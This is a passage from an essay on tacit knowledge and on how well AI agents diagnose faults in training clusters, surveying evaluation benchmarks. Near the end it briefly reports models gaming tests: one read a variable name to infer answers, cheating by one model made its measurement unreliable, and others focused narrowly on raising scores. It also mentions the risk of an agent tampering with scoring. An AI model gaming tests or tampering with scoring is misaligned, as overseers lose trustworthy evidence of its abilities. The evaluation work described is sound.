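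They also warn that if language models learned from speech in general, nobody could control what the models absorbed. Scientists avoid this problem by being careful about whom they admit to their groups. A company's incident channel is similarly restricted, so the warning applies less to an agent that learns from one team.

According to the research programme that Collins helped to found, someone who spends long enough talking with a group can learn to pass as a member in conversation. This makes it more plausible that an agent could learn to discuss faults as an engineer does. But an agent that can discuss a fault may not be able to fix it, as the failure of the TEA laser's two go-betweens suggests.

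### Dreyfus and the chess computer

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts don't follow rules. With his brother Stuart, he described five stages of learning a skill, with driving as the example. A novice changes gear at the speed her instructor gave her. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver has too many signs to consider one by one, so he relies more on intuition. A proficient driver recognises whole traffic situations, and an expert responds to them fluently without being able to say how. If this is right, an expert system built from rules would be stuck near the novice stage, however many rules its programmers added.

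Dreyfus applied the argument to chess, where masters see promising and threatening areas of the board instead of working through every move. He became known for predicting that no computer would beat a grandmaster, and IBM's Deep Blue later did. Dreyfus replied that he had meant programs that tried to imitate how masters choose a few plausible moves, and that Deep Blue had won by massive calculation, but he conceded that he "had no right to talk of necessity."

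Collins thinks Dreyfus confused the limits of people with the limits of knowledge. People play chess by intuition because they can't calculate far enough ahead. He suggests that if players lived long enough to spend a hundred years on each move, grandmasters would calculate too, because they would win more games that way. He also doubts that Dreyfus's five stages describe every skill. Nobody starts riding a bicycle by following rules for balance, and a copy typist has little left to learn after the third stage.

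Some of an engineer's intuition may likewise make up for limited time. She can't check every operation on thousands of chips, so she guesses where a fault lies. ByteDance's OpGuard replaces some of that guessing with a mechanical comparison of two runs. It found the faults, although its method is closer to how Deep Blue played than to how an expert thinks.

Dreyfus's argument is stronger where calculation is too expensive. For example, a team can't repeat a month-long run on 10,000 chips every time the loss looks odd. But he was arguing against programs that follow rules written by people, and a program that learns from examples doesn't need such rules. His argument works against machine learning only if the examples or the practice are inadequate, which may be true for the largest runs.

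### Skill that belongs to a group

In 2010, Collins regrouped tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why nobody has made it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason, such as when someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to know. It includes four of his earlier five kinds (concealed, ostensive and unrecognized knowledge, and mismatched salience). People could state any one piece of it but never all of it at once, because new pieces keep appearing. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the TEA-laser builders knew was relational.

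Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing a bicycle that no rider can think fast enough to use, though a robot might be able to. Because Collins includes the brain, a chess master's feel for a position counts as somatic, and an engineer's feel for a loss curve would too. Collins thinks machines can generally take over this kind of skill without much difficulty.

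Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or a group. People acquire it by living among others who have it, and they have to keep up as it changes. One of Collins's examples is knowing how close to walk to a stranger in the street, which depends on circumstances that no list of rules could fully cover. He says this is the only kind of tacit knowledge that people can't make explicit, and he limits even that claim to "as far as we can foresee". In a presentation on artificial intelligence, Collins argued that computers won't be able to mimic human performance until they can be embedded in social life.

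The same job can involve all three. Collins thinks that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but that judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable is collective. Engineers make similar judgements about training runs, alongside many that depend mainly on the machines:

| Task | What settles the question | How far the skill is collective |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the chip that caused a hang | Which chip never joined the operation | Hardly at all |
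| Choosing how to split a model | Measured speed and memory | Hardly at all |
| Judging whether a loss spike will pass | The loss some time later | Very little |
| Deciding whether an alarm is worth waking someone for | The fault, and what colleagues expect | Partly |
| Guessing whether new code or hardware is to blame | A test, though it helps to know whose code tends to break | Partly |
| Stopping a run that works but disappoints | What the company is willing to accept | Largely |
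| Deciding whether a run of record size is faulty | Argument within the team, since nobody knows what the loss should be | Largely |

Engineers probably spend most of their working hours on tasks near the top of this table. The tasks near the bottom are rarer and harder to check, but a wrong decision there can waste a whole run. Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that collective knowledge is particularly important in new research, where scientists with conflicting results have to judge one another's competence. Engineers may have to do the same on a run of record size.

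Collins may also exaggerate how special this kind of knowledge is. If Turner is right that people can come to understand one another without anything collective, an agent that works with a team and takes its corrections could learn what a human recruit learns, as far as its abilities allow. On Collins's view, the agent would have to become a member of the team in some fuller sense, which is harder to define and test.

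Membership includes telling colleagues the truth, and Collins doubts that language models can do this reliably. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one seemed not to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. Collins attributes such errors to how the models learn. A child first learns what is true in a family whose members agree about the names of things, whereas a language model starts with the internet, where every opinion is available. A follow-up paper, *More problems of large language models*, sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds.

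An engineer who says she has tested a switch expects her colleagues to believe her, and if an agent made up the test, the team could lose days. Software can check whether the agent ran the test, because its commands leave a record. It is harder to check whether an agent can identify problems that are beyond its ability. Collins and Thorne say that experts assess their own expertise before they make a claim and that language models don't. An agent that can't make this assessment can't judge when to wake an engineer for help.

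### Novices with AI help in two other trades

Researchers have tested whether, in other kinds of work, AI systems can pass skill on to beginners. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support workers whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats, and found that novices improved the most. The assistant had learned from earlier support conversations, including those of expert workers, and the researchers think it spread the best workers' habits to the newest ones.

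Hong and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in February 2026. In their randomised trial, novices worked in a physical biology laboratory, some with help from language models and some without. The help did not significantly improve their results on the main measure.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is that the laboratory work was done by hand. A support worker can send a suggested reply unchanged, but a laboratory novice has to turn advice into movements and notice when they go wrong. The novices also had to know what to ask, which mismatched salience makes difficult, whereas the support assistant could read the whole conversation and make suggestions without being asked.

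Laboratory work also consists of long chains of steps, and one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Suppose a procedure has five steps and help raises the chance of getting each one right from 60% to 70%. The chance of completing all five rises from 8% to 17%, a difference that a small trial could easily miss. The help could therefore have been useful even if the result wasn't statistically significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones might do better.

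Cluster engineering needs little manual skill apart from reseating cables and replacing parts, and an agent can read the logs and type the commands itself. This is a reason to expect the result from customer support to carry over. But as in laboratory work, a hard diagnosis can take days and many steps, and an early wrong turn can waste most of them. Both studies also tested people who had AI help, so neither shows how well an AI system would do alone.

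### Copying a trained model

Developers can copy a trained model exactly and run as many copies as their chips allow. By contrast, each new weapons designer took years to train, however many experienced designers the laboratory already had.

Copying is especially valuable for rare faults. Suppose twenty engineers have each worked on three different large runs, 60 in all. If a fault appears in one run in twenty, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has seen it, but on average only about three of them have. The others have to hear about it from colleagues. The records of all 60 runs would have the same 95% chance of including the fault, and if they did, every copy of a model trained on them would have learned from it.

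Copies of a model also share its blind spots. Twenty engineers with different experience might disagree about what to test next when faced with a bug as unexpected as the one in the GPT-4.5 run, but twenty copies of one model may all suggest much the same tests. A copy's knowledge also becomes outdated when the team changes or moves to a new cluster, unless the copy keeps learning on the job.

A model that can diagnose faults doesn't necessarily make the skill explicit. Collins considers a skill explicable, in one sense, if a machine can carry it out. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's ability to ride a bicycle doesn't change what a human rider knows. Likewise, engineers might rely on a trained model's diagnoses for years and still be unable to state the rules behind them. They could then lose the skill themselves, even though the company would still have it in the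 model.

If a laboratory had trained a model on years of its engineers' work, the model file would contain some of their skill. A thief who took that file along with the laboratory's documents would get some of the kind of skill that the physicists Collins studied could acquire only by visiting one another.

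## What tests show of AI agents doing this work

OpenAI has tested its models on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 research and engineering bottlenecks from its own work that each delayed a major project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs. OpenAI gives the model the relevant code and the files that the run left behind, and the model has to explain what went wrong, such as why training slowed down unexpectedly or why a reading looked odd. The score is the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt.

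The published scores are all very low. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored highest, at 2%. In its report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI gave the highest score as 8.33%, for the older GPT-5.2-Codex. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared three models, and the highest score was 5.8%, again for an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex. A score of 8.33% equals 5 successes in 60 attempts, which would fit three attempts at each problem. One success more or less would then move the score by 1.7 points, so the order of these models may be due to chance.

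OpenAI dropped the test with GPT-5.6 because a review had found that some problems couldn't be solved under the test conditions. Its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, therefore has no score. OpenAI hasn't said how many problems were faulty. Even if half were, GPT-5.2-Codex would have solved only one in six of the rest.

It would be useful to know why those problems were unsolvable. Somebody may have left out a file. Or the model may have had every existing file and still lacked something the original team used, such as access to a particular machine or a colleague's memory of an earlier failure. Problems of the second kind show what documents leave out, even though they make bad test questions.

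OpenAI has kept a second test, made from 41 real bugs in its research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives Astra's score as 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI still places Astra below its "High" threshold for self-improvement, which it has defined as matching a good mid-career research engineer.

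People at OpenAI solved all these bugs, so in a sense the human score is 100%. But they had more time and could presumably ask one another, and the test can't include a bug that nobody solved. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that would have taken a researcher longer, even when OpenAI gave credit for any help that would have got the researcher moving again, including a partial explanation.

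The score doesn't show how well Astra would handle a cluster. OpenAI says many debugging tasks require searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. A model could do well on such tasks by reading code and logs carefully, without knowing how a particular network behaves under load.

### Questions written after the cause is known

Anyone who turns an old fault into a test question already knows the cause. The model is given a question that reveals something is wrong and usually names the symptom to explain, and the supplied files should include the evidence. Because the question writer has already decided what deserves attention, the test removes much of the mismatch between what stands out and what matters.

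A test question based on Hugging Face's random seed bug, for example, might ask why SmolLM3 was doing worse than SmolLM2, and a capable model could probably work through the differences between them. But the engineers first had to think of comparing the two, and the question would give the model under test that comparison.

Six of OpenAI's 41 tasks give the model less of this help. They involve misbehaving models or badly designed training environments that OpenAI had found in real experiments, and the model under test has to rediscover the problem without a hint about what to look for. These tasks come closest to testing whether a model can detect problems on its own, but the total score doesn't show how Astra did on them. Astra missed nine of the 41 tasks, so it could have failed all six and still scored 78%.

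Biologists have the same difficulty when they write questions about tacit knowledge. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. According to OpenAI, answering some of them requires knowing people in the field, and answering others requires having tried the procedure. But a fact printed as one of four options is no longer tacit. A model only has to recognise it, whereas a newcomer in a laboratory would have to discover that it mattered.

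Experts scored 80% on these questions when OpenAI took their most common answer to each. Astra answered 63% correctly. Its score rises to 90% if refusals count as successes, which is how OpenAI counts them when it wants a cautious estimate of a dangerous ability. Astra's real knowledge probably lies between those two scores.

TroubleshootingBench is a better test because the model has to write its own answer. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and that weren't available online. For each one, they invented three realistic mistakes and described the failed results. Astra explained 48% of the failures. OpenAI also tested 12 other scientists with doctorates, whose 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

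Those scientists knew the field but had never used these particular procedures, much like an experienced engineer on her first day at a new cluster. Astra beat most of the scientists. OpenAI doesn't give a score for people who had used the procedures for years, who would be the right comparison for judging whether a model could replace an existing team.

On a similar test with mistakes in published procedures, Astra scored 41%, below the experts' 80th percentile of 54%. One would expect the opposite if the model's main advantage were having read more than anyone else. The two tests used different experts and different kinds of mistake, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that unpublished procedures are especially hard for models.

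A model that answers written questions well may also be of little help with laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, according to OpenAI, 5.2% of the novices with language models completed the main set of procedures, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

Agents can sometimes find things nobody knew. In a security test, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Experts supervised it for safety but couldn't offer knowledge or ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

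This is good evidence that an agent can search for more than a day without an expert to steer it. But Astra had the source code and could check each idea by running it. An engineer who suspects that a record-size training run has gone wrong can't check her ideas so easily.

### Faults in running systems

Other researchers have tested agents on live faults, mostly in online services. Site reliability engineers keep such services running, and much of their work resembles that of a training engineer on call. *SREGym* (2026) causes failures in running software and gives an agent 30 minutes to find the cause and then stop the damage. In some runs, the benchmark adds two random two-minute disturbances every five minutes, so the agent has to work out which signs to ignore.

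Stratus, an agent designed for this work, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It correctly diagnosed 51.5% or 61.5% of the failures, depending on whether there were extra disturbances, and fixed or contained 61.1% or 78.5%. Its end-to-end success rate was 39.6% or 54.8%. That rate presumably counts only failures that Stratus both diagnosed correctly and fixed or contained, which would mean it fixed or contained another 22 to 24% without correctly identifying the cause, as Argonne's recovery software did with its hang.

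Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged whether the diagnoses were correct, including those Stratus made with the same model. A model may accept a wrong explanation it would have produced itself, so the diagnosis scores are less certain than the scores for fixing the fault.

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 500 failures, with causes labelled by experts, from systems made of many small cooperating programs. They object that existing benchmarks score only the final answer. An agent that always blames the network, for example, would get credit whenever the network is at fault, regardless of its reasoning.

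The two systems in this benchmark, HipsterShop and the OpenTelemetry Demo Store, are demonstration online shops, convenient for researchers because anyone can run them. No team has looked after them for years and learned which alarms are harmless, so an agent is at no disadvantage for being new to them.

In *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on faults in the code itself, using 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems. The agents repeatedly suffered from tunnel vision, which the researchers attribute to a lack of explicit structure in the agents' reasoning. The agents also gave inconsistent results because they didn't use their tools with the same scope each time.

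Experienced engineers also fixate on one explanation, as Hugging Face's did when they kept suspecting hardware. But most of the evidence for a code bug is in the code, so this fixation suggests a lack of ability more than of local knowledge.

Bugs from well-known systems may also make a test too easy, because a model could have been trained on descriptions of them. OpenAI found a clear case of such recall in a security benchmark, where Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw it recalled.

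*L4* (2025) examines 428 training-job failures on a company's platform between May 2023 and April 2024. It uses three kinds of patterns in the logs to find the events, machines, stages and training steps that point to the fault. Cross-job patterns appear when engineers compare one job with others, spatial patterns when they compare machines, and temporal patterns when they compare different moments in the same job.

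Engineers who regularly read logs make such comparisons by habit, and *L4* turns that habit into a procedure that doesn't need a language model. The company has used the procedure on its platform. It reduces how much a person or an agent has to read, but it can't help with a fault that leaves nothing unusual in the logs, such as correlated random seeds.

None of these benchmarks puts an agent in charge of a training run across many machines, and success with online services may not carry over. When one part of an online shop fails, other parts often keep working, which helps to locate the fault. In a training job, one slow machine slows all the others, so the fault is harder to locate. A wrong guess is also more disruptive, because testing it may mean stopping the whole run.

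### Small training jobs and company-wide figures

The tests in which agents do train models are much smaller. In OpenAI's NanoGPT test, an agent gets one H100 chip and has to make a small language model reach a set quality as quickly as possible. OpenAI calculates the score as

(baseline time − agent's time) ÷ baseline time

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it takes 27.62% of the baseline time, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on this test, but OpenAI warns that it doesn't show that a model could design and operate a frontier training run.

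Anthropic has reported much larger speed-ups on a similar task, in which its models rewrite code that trains a small model. The models made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. On OpenAI's scale, these would be scores of 67% and 98%. But a speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so Anthropic's figure doesn't mean that its models are far better than OpenAI's best human. The rise over eleven months is more informative because it shows that the models got much better at this task, although the task doesn't involve a cluster.

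An agent can try many settings in a short job and see which work, so these tests can detect skill that comes from practice and that nobody has stated as rules. OpenAI also tests whether agents can write kernels for its own hardware, and reports that Astra writes them well. There should be little public writing about that hardware. Astra had reference materials and could test its code, so it may have learned the rest by trial and error. The result would be weaker evidence of such learning if OpenAI had trained the model on its internal code.

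Agents still make poor choices when they have more freedom. In another OpenAI test, an agent has five hours and one chip to improve an existing model, sometimes SmolLM3. OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models often fell back on a few strategies and sometimes focused too narrowly on raising the test score. This looks like the tunnel vision that Jiang and colleagues found in debugging.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The 26% covers many kinds of task, from writing code to running experiments, and doesn't measure how often Claude deals with a failing cluster.

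OpenAI said in the same month that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length alone, whatever their success rate. This figure, too, doesn't separate cluster work from other research, and it combines different kinds of help. An engineer might have told the agent that a machine was unreliable, which supplies missing knowledge, or pointed out an error in its reasoning, which makes up for missing ability.

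### Separating missing knowledge from missing ability

Existing tests could each detect some kinds of tacit knowledge on Collins's list, but not others.

| Test | Is there a cluster? | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Only through code and files from past runs | Use of details concealed from outsiders, and of unrecognized knowledge in code | Anything the team never recorded |
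| OpenAI's 41 research bugs | Not clear | The same and, in six tasks, whether the model notices a problem unprompted | What a colleague would have said |
| NanoGPT and OpenAI's kernel test | No | Ostensive or uncognized skill gained by practice | A team's habits and faults that need many machines |
| *SREGym* | Live services, but no training | Ability to tell relevant signs from irrelevant ones | Years of experience with one system |
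| Cai and colleagues | Services, but no training | Recognition of what a failure looks like, which is partly ostensive | Whether the agent would have noticed the failure |
| *DistDebug-Bench* | Distributed software, but no training | Little tacit knowledge, since most of the evidence is in code | Local hardware and habits |

A laboratory could learn more by giving an agent the same faults under four conditions, with and without the team's written history, and with and without an engineer to question. Experienced engineers from outside the company would try the faults under the same conditions. The following results are invented, to show how to read such a test:

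| Help available | Agent solves | Outside engineers solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45% |
| Written history | 60% | 65% |
| An engineer to question | 55% | 75% |
| Both | 70% | 90% |

Here the written history adds 20 points for both the agent and the outsiders, so the agent had lacked knowledge that was in the files, and used it as well as people did once it was provided. Being able to question an engineer as well adds another 25 points for the outsiders but only 10 for the agent. The team therefore knows useful things that it hasn't written down, and the agent is worse than the outsiders at getting or using them. Even the outsiders can't solve the last 10% of faults, which may depend on skill that nobody can put into words, or may just be very hard.

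The laboratory could then let the engineer volunteer information instead of only answering questions. If the agent's score rose sharply, its main problem would have been mismatched salience, as it was for some visitors to the laser laboratories. If its score stayed the same, the agent probably couldn't use what the engineer told it.

The engineer should know the cluster but not the cause of the fault, or she might reveal it. The history mustn't include the solution either. Small clues are easy to overlook. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, early versions of Astra used the name of a variable in the test software to infer how many answers were correct.

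Developers can clear an agent's memory and give it the same fault again under another condition. Engineers would remember the answer, so the laboratory would need a separate group of them for each condition, which would probably be the most expensive part of the experiment. The laboratory would also need many faults. With 41 faults, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect most of the differences in the invented table.

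Tests should include some healthy jobs, because a test made up entirely of faulty ones can't measure false alarms. If one job in 20 is faulty, an agent that catches 90% of faults but also flags 10% of healthy jobs will be right in only about a third of its alarms (0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095) = 32%). The false alarms could cause engineers to stop many healthy runs.

The agent also shouldn't be able to pass by silencing an alarm or tampering with the scoring. According to OpenAI, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it didn't consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust.

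A laboratory couldn't afford to cause hundreds of faults at full scale, but it could test an agent on faults that occur anyway. The agent would watch a large run with read-only access and record its diagnosis and the test it would run next, before the engineers had found the cause. It would have to notice the fault and find the relevant files itself. The laboratory would then compare the agent's notes with the engineers' eventual diagnosis, leaving out faults that nobody ever explained, like Argonne's hang.
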